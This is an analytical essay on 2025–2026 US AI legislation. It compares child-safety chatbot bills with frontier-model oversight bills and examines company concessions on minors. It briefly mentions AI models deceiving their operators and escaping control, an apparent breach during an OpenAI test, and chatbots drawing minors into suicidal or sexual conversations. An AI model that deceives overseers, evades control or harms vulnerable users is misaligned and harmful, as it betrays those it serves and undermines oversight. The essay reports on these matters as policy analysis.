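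The children's provisions probably won HB 286 allies and publicity but didn't protect it, because opponents objected to the frontier half and could support protections for children elsewhere. I see no sign that the provisions hurt the bill. A frontier-only bill would probably have drawn the same memo and fewer protests.

On June 23, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in a primary. The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, but not that voters rewarded him for it. McCay had sponsored a bill that could have split Salt Lake County, in a plan that involved Fiefia's town of Herriman, and voters may have cared more about that local dispute than about a frontier bill that never came to a floor vote.

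### Whether the same states pass both

California and New York have laws for minors and laws for frontier developers. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) cites a law firm's guide that covers RAISE and the state's rules on AI companions together. Washington and Colorado have chatbot laws but no frontier laws. Utah, which has passed laws on social media, data portability and AI in mental health, passed neither a chatbot law nor a frontier law in 2026.

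In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech introduced a bill much like Utah's, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, but the bill that became law, SB 315, covers only catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes SB 315's sponsorship as "broadly bipartisan", whereas all seven sponsors of California's SB 243 were Democrats. A frontier bill can evidently attract support from both parties without mentioning children, at least in a state where the White House has little influence over the legislature.

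Support for the two California bills overlapped heavily. The state Senate gave final approval to SB 243 by 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and to SB 53 by 29 to 8. Roll calls in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) show that at least four of SB 243's seven sponsors voted for SB 53 at some stage. But Democrats dominate the legislature and most of them voted for both bills, so the overlap is little evidence that senators connected the two subjects.

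The same caution applies to comparisons between states, because a state that is active on one technology issue tends to be active on others. Suppose that 10 of the 50 states are active on technology, and each has a 50% chance of passing a chatbot law and, independently, a 50% chance of passing a frontier law. In the other 40 states, each chance is 5%. On average, seven states would pass a chatbot law, seven would pass a frontier law and 2.6 would pass both. Of the states with a chatbot law, 37% would also have a frontier law, against 10% of the rest. Chatbot laws would appear to make frontier laws more than three times as likely, even though neither affects the other in this example.

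The order of events is better evidence, and it doesn't suggest that the campaigns helped pass the frontier laws. SB 53 descends from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, a month before Megan Garcia filed the first of the families' lawsuits. New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, before the Raine family sued OpenAI and Garcia testified in Congress. In both states, legislators were already working on frontier bills when chatbot deaths became a national issue. The campaigns could still have made the governors more willing to sign, but both signed only after legislators had accepted weaker terms, which suggests that the companies' objections influenced them more.

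Counting states also understates the effect of the frontier laws. Washington's chatbot law protects children in Washington, but Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three frontier laws already amount to a national standard in practice. Frontier advocates need laws in only a few large states, while children's advocates need them in nearly every state or from Congress. The two movements therefore have less reason to work together in state capitals than the similarity of their laws suggests.

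## Whether child-safety bills and frontier bills compete in Congress

The two movements can mostly ignore each other in state capitals, but in Congress they compete for time in some of the same committees and on the Senate floor. A popular child-safety bill could therefore delay a bill on frontier developers even if nobody wanted that. There was one clear case of this in 2025 and 2026, and the delay lasted a few weeks. The popular child-safety bills mostly stalled too, so it is hard to blame them for the lack of a frontier law.

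### Limited attention and spillover

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones base their account of policy change on the limits of attention. Congressional committees can work on many subjects at once, but party leaders and the full chambers can take up only a few at a time, so an issue may go years with little change and then change a great deal in one burst. Baumgartner and Jones also stress the venue, meaning the body with authority over an issue, because a proposal that fails in one committee might succeed in another.

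John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes "policy windows", short periods when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. If windows are short, a bill that takes up one keeps other bills out. But Kingdon also described spillover, in which a law on one subject makes a law on a related subject more likely by setting a precedent and leaving a coalition in place. The political scientist Jack Walker had traced such a sequence in the Senate's safety legislation, from cars in 1966 to coal mines in 1969 and workplaces in 1970.

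Competition and spillover could both occur in the same Congress. Bills in different committees should be able to advance together, and competition should be worst on the Senate floor. Spillover should appear later, when sponsors, wording or allies from one law carry over to the next.

### Two bills from the same senators

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored a frontier bill and a child-safety bill within a month of each other in 2025. In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, a statement from his office, Blumenthal said that the two had begun working on AI in 2023 and that the child-safety bill had "directly resulted" from that work. Their 2023 framework proposed licensing developers of advanced models and covered consumers and children under a separate heading. The senators pushed their child-safety bill forward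 without any frontier provisions, which the pretext theory doesn't predict, although a believer in that theory could cite the bill's origins as support.

They introduced the frontier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), on September 29, 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. No company could release such a model without complying, and fines would start at $1 million a day. The department would test for loss of control, deception of a model's operators and possible use as a weapon, among other dangers. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would also draft options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including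 potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release a model with alarming results. The government would learn of the danger but could not block the release because of it. The ban also covers only release outside the developer's custody, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from running the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, although the department could have examined the unreleased model.

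The child-safety bill is the GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced on October 28, 2025. Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) prints the original beside the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved. The committee narrowed the requirement for accounts and proof of age from nearly every chatbot to AI companions only, and companies would have to bar minors from companions. It would be a crime to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill themselves or commit violence. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the committee raised the maximum criminal fine to $250,000 per offence and dropped a requirement that chatbots remind users every 30 minutes that they are not human.

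### Why one bill moved and the other did not

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. The reported bill, formally the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), went to the full Senate on May 11 with 19 cosponsors (13 Democrats and six Republicans), and its published record shows no later action. Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House companion on April 30, and Moore's office was still seeking a committee vote on it in June, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*.

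The Risk Evaluation Act had only one cosponsor, Blumenthal, when it was introduced. As of June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), listed no action since the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee nine months earlier.

Because both bills have the same sponsors, the frontier bill's failure can't be explained by its sponsors' lack of standing or skill. Of the several explanations that remain, the most obvious is that protecting children from sexual or suicidal conversations with a machine is an easier subject. Victims' families attended the committee vote, and no comparable group could attend for the frontier bill. The bills would also place different demands on industry, since a company can give up its under-18 companion users more easily than it can open its model weights to the government.

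The two bills also went to different committees. The GUARD Act creates federal crimes, so it went to Judiciary, where both sponsors sit and where Hawley had chaired the hearing with Megan Garcia. The Risk Evaluation Act went to Commerce under Ted Cruz, who months earlier had tried to stop states from regulating AI. Baumgartner and Jones would expect the choice of committee to matter, and it may explain what happened to each bill as much as the bill's subject does.

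Most AI bills never get a committee vote, as Kris Kobach complained when Kansas sued OpenAI. It was therefore normal that the Risk Evaluation Act didn't get one, and the GUARD Act's progress is the exception that needs explaining.

Nothing suggests that the GUARD Act took the frontier bill's place in Judiciary. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026), senators at the same meeting voted on six nominees and a carjacking bill and postponed eight nominees and four other bills, none of them about AI. In September 2026, while the GUARD Act was waiting for a floor vote, its sponsors wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their frontier bill, the Risk Evaluation Act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their warning that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The letter shows that the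 two senators still wanted the frontier bill even though they had a popular alternative, but it came after the Hugging Face breach, so it cannot show that the child-safety campaign helped the frontier bill.

Marsha Blackburn had already tried to move both ideas together. The contents page of her March 2026 draft, published by her office, lists the GUARD Act, one of the most popular AI bills in the Senate, as Title V. Title VI is an "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" to test frontier models, the same name that Hawley and Blumenthal had used. The package did not advance as a whole, but the GUARD Act cleared committee on its own six weeks later.

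### Popular bills that also stalled

None of the main child-safety bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. If they were crowding out frontier bills, one would expect at least some of them to have become law.

| Bill | Committee | Furthest recorded step | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Senate Judiciary | Cleared committee 22–0; on the Senate calendar from May 11 | No floor vote scheduled |
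| Risk Evaluation Act | Senate Commerce | Referred to committee, September 2025 | No committee action |
| KIDS Act | House Energy and Commerce | Passed the House 267–117 on June 29 | Senators who want a duty of care |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Senate Commerce | Cleared committee on August 5 | One senator's objection on September 30; a rival House text |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Senate Commerce | Referred to committee, June 2026 | Introduced late in the Congress |

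The KIDS Act, a package of online-safety measures, would restrict minors' use of disappearing messages, require age checks on pornography sites and make chatbots disclose that they are AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). It would not override state AI laws, but PYMNTS reports that Senate negotiators were expected to reopen that question. If they added preemption, the package could void state frontier laws, which would damage frontier oversight more than any loss of floor time.

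The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, is the Senate's older and stronger bill. It would require platforms to design their features with reasonable care to prevent harms such as sexual exploitation, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 to 3 in 2024. In 2026 the Commerce Committee approved the new version without dissent (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). On September 30 Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

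A bill can still pass after one objection, but the majority leader must then schedule votes to end debate, which need 60 senators and can take most of a week of floor time. According to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*, sponsors could still try this after the election, but all the bills would expire when the Congress ended on January 3, 2027. The Senate was due back on November 9, which left eight weeks, including two major holidays, to do this and finish its other work.

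The two chambers' versions of KOSA are the clearest case of competition between bills, and both are about children. The House put its own version, without the duty of care, into the KIDS Act. Blumenthal and Blackburn refused to support it, and Maria Cantwell called the package "bad legislation with a good title". She feared that Congress would pass the weaker text and think it had dealt with the problem. Leicht makes the same argument about narrow fixes and frontier law. In this case, the sponsors of the stronger rule had enough influence to hold up the weaker one, but that has left them with neither so far.

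John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on June 23. It would require risk assessments before children use a chatbot, and yearly independent audits with public summaries (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Of the children's bills, its requirements most resemble frontier oversight. It also went to the Commerce Committee, so it would need time from the same senators as the Risk Evaluation Act.

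These bills took little floor time. The House passed the KIDS Act under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes. Blumenthal's request took moments. The bills took more time in committee, where members of House Energy and Commerce spent months negotiating the package.

### Age checks, speech and the duty of care

Civil-liberties groups helped slow the children's bills, though their objections differ from bill to bill. They object to the GUARD Act mainly because of its age checks. Before the committee vote, EFF warned that companies facing heavy penalties would "restrict access, limit features, or block minors entirely", according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*. Critics thought teenagers could lose homework help and adults would have to give sensitive documents to chatbot companies. Alex Padilla, a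 California Democrat, voted for the bill but wanted its age checks changed because of what a data breach could expose. Cruz, who had just introduced a rival bill built around family accounts that parents manage, also voted yes and asked for revisions.

The sponsors responded partly by rewriting the bill. The new text would let a company rely on age information already held by a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system, and would require it to minimize the data it collects. Limiting the checks to companions addressed much of the homework objection. But EFF still considers the definitions unclear, and it has a point. A chatbot can count as a companion if it simulates emotional interaction and takes part in conversations involving a user's "emotional disclosures". That could describe ChatGPT when a teenager confides in it, as Adam Raine did. The age check would then apply to a general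 assistant, which may be what the sponsors want.

Blumenthal's spoken reply was weaker. He predicted that companies would invoke the First Amendment and urged senators to listen to the parents instead. Parents' testimony can establish that a product is dangerous without settling whether a particular restriction on speech is constitutional.

KOSA's critics object to its duty of care. Paul argues that it would make platforms remove lawful material to avoid liability, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposes both KOSA and the KIDS Act on free-speech grounds. Ed Markey voted for KOSA in committee but fears that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people. The bill includes a provision that it doesn't require age checks. But some platforms may adopt them anyway to identify the users the rules protect, while others could extend the protections to everyone, according to the Congressional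 Research Service, as cited by Biometric Update.

The free-speech objection is much weaker against a duty of care for frontier AI developers. KOSA would give platforms a duty to prevent harms such as anxiety and eating disorders, which can come from reading lawful posts. A duty to isolate an AI agent during a hacking test doesn't restrict what anyone can read. Still, a court ruling against KOSA would give opponents an easy argument against any "duty of care," so frontier bills would do better to specify the precautions they require.

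### Whether frontier work lost time

Cruz cancelled the pre-recess session on the Senate's frontier bill in favour of child safety, which is evidence that child-safety bills displaced frontier work. His committee approved KOSA and three other children's measures on August 5, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

The loss was probably small, because the frontier bill still had no public text in mid-September and an earlier session might have achieved little. Cruz may also have welcomed a popular reason to postpone a subject that divided his party. By September he was back in talks with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. They were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers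 take reasonable precautions, and to send government auditors to test their products.

Other obstacles were larger and did not depend on concern about companion chatbots. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. President Trump said existing law gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he would not sign new rules.

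There are also some signs of spillover. Cruz and Klobuchar were the lead sponsors of the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The law, inspired by a case involving Texas schoolgirls, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Sixteen months later the same two senators were negotiating a frontier bill. The earlier law is at most part of the reason they worked together again, because their committee roles might have brought them together anyway. Cruz chairs Commerce, and Klobuchar was the Democrats' main negotiator.

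Hawley's next proposal borrows more directly from child-safety policy. On September 30 he used a Senate hearing to promote legislation that would make companies liable for AI agents they design recklessly. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Garcia had asked Hawley's subcommittee a year earlier to protect product-liability law, and the GUARD Act also punishes companies for recklessness. Recklessness is a common standard in criminal law, so the similarity proves little by itself, but Hawley was applying the same approach to child safety and AI agents.

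Hawley may have been moving away from testing, however. Two weeks before the hearing, he had asked for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act, but MeriTalk's account of the hearing does not mention the bill. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and wanted to talk about holding companies accountable instead. Under liability, the government would act only after the damage, whereas his earlier bill would have tested models first. If child-safety politics influenced this choice, it strengthened one kind of frontier law and weakened another. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that even this position put him at odds with much of his party.

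### After the election

House members' plans after the midterms give frontier AI its own place on the agenda. Lau and colleagues report that members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with more than two dozen members. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who cosponsored the Kill Switch Act, will chair it. The caucus intends to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Caucuses can't hold official hearings or vote on legislation, so this one can supply expertise and sponsors but not committee time.

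A select committee could give AI its own venue in Congress. Ted Lieu had privately pitched the idea to Democratic leaders before the election, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule it out. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, and child-safety bills don't seem to have been a factor. Select committees usually can't send bills to the floor, so the main benefit would be investigations.

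Nvidia was the strongest rival for Congress's attention in early December. Congress scheduled hearings with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and members of both parties pushed to add limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Democrats said they would also examine whether AI companies disclose safety incidents, but that work will have to compete with the Nvidia inquiry for the same investigators.

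In 2027, the Commerce Committee will be the place to watch for one kind of bill displacing the other. Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to lead it. She has insisted on KOSA's duty of care, and in October 2026 she released a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would face less pressure than Cruz did to choose between child safety and catastrophic risk. But Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so a contested bill of either kind will need votes from at least four Republicans to end debate.

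## Company concessions on minors and the pressure for regulation

Congress had passed none of the main child-safety bills by early December 2026, but from late 2024 Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI each restricted what minors could do with their chatbots, usually within weeks of a lawsuit, a leak or a hearing. Bills and lawsuits multiplied after these safeguards appeared, so the safeguards did little to reduce the pressure on the companies. This runs against Leicht's diversion theory, which predicts that such safeguards use up legislators' interest before anyone writes a law on frontier systems. The companies had more success in shaping the laws that states went on to pass.

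### Why a company might restrain itself

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models political action as an investment. People who want a law have to find one another, raise money and persuade officials, and they will do so only if they expect the benefits to outweigh the money and effort. Much as an established firm can keep a rival out of its market by making entry unprofitable, a firm can discourage campaigners by restraining itself more than it otherwise would. This leaves them better off and gives them less reason to organise.

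Suppose campaigners value a child-safety law at 30, the law has an even chance of passing, and the campaign costs 10. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the campaign is worthwhile. The company then adds safeguards that the campaigners value at 12, so the law would add only 18 to what they already have. Its expected benefit falls to 0.5 × 18 = 9, which is less than the campaign costs.

The campaigners are better off accepting the concession, which gives them 12 without any spending, than fighting, which would have brought them an average of 5 after costs. Maxwell and colleagues work out conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off, counting what each would have spent on influencing policy.

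People outside the bargain lose when the campaign stops. If the law would also have included a frontier rule worth 8 to the wider public, the public loses that rule's expected value of 4. But if the campaigners want the frontier rule themselves, the law would add 18 + 8 = 26 to what they have, for an expected benefit of 13, and they continue the campaign.

However, the company could respond by offering more. Any concession worth more than 10 ends a campaign that is only about children. If the campaign also demands the frontier rule, the concession must be worth more than 18, but it can consist entirely of better protection for children. So if the two movements ally, the company must offer more to settle, but the settlement won't necessarily include a frontier rule.

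Concessions can also fail to stop a campaign. If campaigners doubt that the safeguards work, or expect the company to withdraw them when attention moves on, they might value them at 6 instead of 12. The law would then be worth 24 more to them than the safeguards, for an expected benefit of 12, so they would keep campaigning. They would also continue if they trusted the safeguards but a shock raised the law's chances from 0.5 to 0.6, since the expected benefit would then be 0.6 × 18, or 10.8.

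### Evidence from environmental policy

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory using data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. This supports the claim that firms restrain themselves when threatened with regulation, but it doesn't show that the restraint prevented a law.

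Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the other step, whether companies' restraint weakens demand for laws. Their experiments measured how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists reached with the help of the conservation society Audubon, and government officials) responded to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

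In his own summary (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra argues that firms may act responsibly to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that costly regulation is unnecessary. The usual explanation is that customers reward corporate responsibility, but some evidence suggests that they care mostly about price. Malhotra's explanation fits the chatbot companies well, because a company that shuts out teenagers loses users and can't expect many adults to sign up because of it.

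The experiments apply only partly to chatbots. A voter who hears about a pollution programme has little at stake, whereas Megan Garcia and Cynthia Montoya had each lost a child before they began to campaign. Chatbot companies also never acted together. In autumn 2025, Character.AI was closing open-ended chat to minors while OpenAI was adding parental controls to a product that teenagers could still use. The effect on officials is the most relevant finding, because legislators and attorneys general decide how far to pursue a complaint after press coverage fades.

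*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad 2017) extends the theory to show how these choices play out over time. In its model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but delays regulation. Without an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to avoid or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts firms. With an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to forestall regulation, which helps firms and hurts activists.

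### What the companies changed, and when

| Date | Company | Safeguard | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate, more restricted model for users under 18 | Two Texas families had sued days earlier |
| August 29, 2025 | Meta | Chatbots trained to avoid self-harm and romantic topics with teenagers | Reuters had published Meta's guidelines on August 14, and 44 attorneys general had written on August 25 |
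| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, including linked accounts, quiet hours and alerts about acute distress | Adam Raine's parents had sued on August 26 |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI | A ban on open-ended chat for under-18s from November 25, with a daily time limit until then | Hawley had introduced the GUARD Act the day before |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction, which guesses from an account's behaviour whether the user is a minor | OpenAI had announced the plan on September 16, the day Garcia testified |
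| January 23, 2026 | Meta | A suspension of teenagers' access to its AI characters | A child-safety trial against Meta was about to open in New Mexico |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections | Florida had sued in June, and other states were investigating |

The announcements closely followed the pressure, as Maxwell and colleagues would expect, but the timing is better evidence about the announcements than about the decisions behind them. Character.AI could not have designed its ban overnight, so the GUARD Act cannot have caused it, though the bill may have determined the day the company announced it. OpenAI made its announcement on the day of the Senate hearing, which also suggests that it had legislators in mind.

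A company that fears lawsuits would behave in much the same way. It would find it harder to defend itself in court after each new death if it had done nothing after the last one, which is roughly Ball's view of why OpenAI acted. The two motives are hard to tell apart, and a company can have both. The difference matters because safeguards adopted for fear of damages would probably last as long as the lawsuits did, while those meant to head off a law could weaken once the danger of a law had passed.

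Leicht also predicts that companies will use their safeguards to blame users, and OpenAI has come close to doing so. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken terms of use that forbid users to get around its protections. Its reply to the October 2026 suits was milder. According to Levy, the company said that its model for teenagers is designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content, and that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks. These measures are reasonable, but OpenAI could also cite them to argue that no new law is needed. That argument is harder to make because Common Sense Media found that some of the protections were not working as intended.

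None of these safeguards concerns catastrophic risk.

### The bargain over a California ballot measure

The clearest bargain between a campaign group and a frontier developer came in California, where citizens can put a proposed law directly to voters. In September 2025 the legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, SB 243 and the stricter LEAD for Kids Act, after what *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes as a lobbying blitz. Governor Newsom vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act in October.

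Common Sense Media, which had backed the vetoed bill, responded by proposing a ballot initiative that month. OpenAI had proposed a rival initiative by December (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense's included new bans on the AI systems that children could use. Both texts provided that the measure with the most "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI could have defeated the stricter measure by getting more votes for its own, without persuading anyone to vote against Common Sense's.

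On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their competing ballot measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* calls the move surprising. The measure would have amended the state constitution and required companies to get independent audits of the risks their chatbots pose to minors, with reports to the attorney general. According to Ballotpedia, it would also have barred chatbots from promoting social isolation or romantic relationships to minors.

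Common Sense Media gave up families' right to sue when it joined OpenAI on a California ballot measure. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that the group's original measure included a private right of action, while the joint version relied on the attorney general and financial penalties. James Steyer, Common Sense's chief executive, called the joint version the strongest measure of its kind in the country and, in a statement published by the group, promised to pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that it could be a model for other states.

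Other groups thought Common Sense had given away too much. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California said the measure would shield companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. In a later letter, described in an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, critics argued that the measure defined harm too narrowly and restricted families' ability to bring claims. If so, it would cut back an existing right, because SB 243 already lets injured users sue.

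The model predicts that a group concerned only with children will settle sooner than one that also wants frontier rules. Common Sense did settle, while Adam Billen of Encode, which works on both agendas, was among the critics. However, the published objections were about children, and organisations with no known interest in frontier models shared them. Encode's frontier work may have made it warier of OpenAI, but the dispute gives no direct evidence of that.

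Billen also complained that OpenAI alone had the legal authority to withdraw the initiative or to pay for the signatures it needed, and that OpenAI had not withdrawn it. An initiative can influence legislation without reaching voters. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, withdrew a privacy initiative after California's legislature passed a privacy law that he could accept. OpenAI could have used its measure in the same way to push legislators towards a law it preferred.

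Because the measure was an initiative, its weaknesses would have been hard to fix. California requires voters to approve legislative changes to an initiative unless the initiative waives the requirement, according to Ballotpedia. If a narrow definition of harm had become part of the constitution, legislators could not later have broadened it on their own. The audits, the part of the measure that frontier advocates most want, would have had the same protection from amendment.

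### Industry's part in drafting state bills

Companies can also help write the laws they can't prevent. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills introduced in early 2026 in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, with duties much like those in SB 243.

The six bills departed from Oregon's law in ways that favoured large companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could cover Meta's and Google's. The bills also limited lawsuits, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. They narrowed when a company had to treat someone as a child. Arizona's protections applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so they would not have covered a 12-year-old using a free chatbot without an account.

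Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing in March. According to an anonymous source in National Public Radio's September 2026 report, Google also worked on the text of a Colorado bill that exempts chatbots inside search engines. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI as members, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill, only a company that had been "consistent on what they want to see". The bills' similar wording makes some coordination likely, but it doesn't show who wrote which text.

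Advocacy groups, like companies, supply legislators with draft text. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) is a model bill whose supporters include survivors' groups, Texas Appleseed and the Virginia Citizens Consumer Council. Its executive statement starts from the premise that chatbots are products, the same theory on which Garcia won her 2025 ruling. Since both sides supply templates, the existence of one is weak evidence against Google. The better criticism is that legislators and parents could see who supported EPIC's text but had to guess who wrote the others.

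The trade group has a fair point about age. A company responsible for every minor it should have recognised has a reason to collect more information about everyone, and Bagchi said there was no way to verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". EFF makes much the same objection to the GUARD Act. But that doesn't justify the exemption for chatbots inside other services, because companies can provide crisis referrals and remind users that they are talking to a machine without knowing their age.

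Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, objects to leaving enforcement to attorneys general who may lack the staff. Iowa and its partners have since dealt with the shortage by hiring private lawyers for a share of any money won. This works for a case against OpenAI, where the sum could be large, but less well for one against the maker of a small companion app that can't pay.

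The exemption is the most damaging of these changes for frontier oversight because it tends to leave small companion apps covered while releasing some of the companies that train the most capable models. State offices will therefore learn less from Google and Meta through chatbot laws.

### Whether the pressure fell

Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026, after all three companies had tightened their rules the previous autumn. The model predicts that there should have been fewer bills after these concessions. States had enacted four new laws by April, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers weigh how best to safeguard kids on chatbots*. Eleven states had such laws by June, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026), and only California and New York had acted before 2026. Four of the eleven were in Transformer's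 group of six, including Nebraska, whose industry-backed bill had looked dead in March, though a state could have passed a different bill from the one Transformer examined.

The GUARD Act cleared a congressional committee without opposition six months after Character.AI's ban. The ban may have helped the bill, because companies have a harder time calling a rule unworkable when one of the best-known companion apps already follows it. The bill's later delay on the Senate floor had no obvious connection to company safeguards.

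Lawsuits also continued, but most of them are poor evidence of whether concessions reduce the pressure for regulation. Seven new suits against OpenAI were filed in California courts on November 6, 2025, less than six weeks after the company launched parental controls. They alleged past harm to users, which no later safeguard could undo. A family in that position has no reason to drop its claim because the company made a concession to the public.

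Lawsuits seeking court orders on companies' future conduct are a fairer test of whether concessions ease the pressure on them. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, about six weeks after the company had closed open-ended chat to minors. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to keep minors off ChatGPT entirely, although OpenAI already had parental controls, age prediction and a version for teenagers. Eight more states sued two weeks later. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* had correctly advised companies to watch for enforcement under existing consumer-protection and privacy laws as well as new statutes.

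Demands also spread from the app towards the underlying model, which Leicht's account does not predict. In December 2025, ten weeks after OpenAI introduced parental controls, attorneys general were already asking for pre-release tests and outside audits of models.

Nobody can observe how much pressure there would have been without the concessions. Perhaps 50 more bills would have appeared, or Congress would have acted. But under the theory, campaigners stop when the remaining gain is too small to justify the cost, and few did. One reason may be that campaigning had become cheaper, since parents, lawyers and advocacy groups had already organised and a bill copied from Oregon takes far less work than the original. In the worked example, if the cost of campaigning falls from 10 to 8, a remaining expected benefit of 9 is enough to keep the campaign going.

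### A slower campaign and a narrower law

When a company's concession slows a campaign, the effect is visible in when laws pass and how many do. A bargain that narrows a law can leave that number unchanged or even raise it. Suppose a strong law is worth 30 to campaigners and has an even chance of passing, while a weaker law is worth 20 and, with industry support, has an 80% chance. The weaker law's expected benefit is 16, against 15 for the strong one. If either campaign takes effort worth 10, both are worth running, but campaigners who maximize expected benefit would choose the weaker law. Anyone who counted statutes would then conclude that the movement was thriving. Attaching a frontier AI rule worth 8 to the strong law would raise that law's expected benefit to 19 if its odds stayed even, and campaigners who valued the rule would hold out for the strong law.

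Regulation appears to have narrowed more than it slowed. According to Governing, a magazine about state and local government, SB 243 shrank considerably from its original draft and lost supporters along the way. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that none of the new chatbot laws of 2025 required risk assessments or audits. Company safeguards may have had little to do with this, and lobbying over the text is a more direct explanation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum also told MLex that legislators were realising how quickly the technology changes, and thought that rules for particular uses might succeed better.

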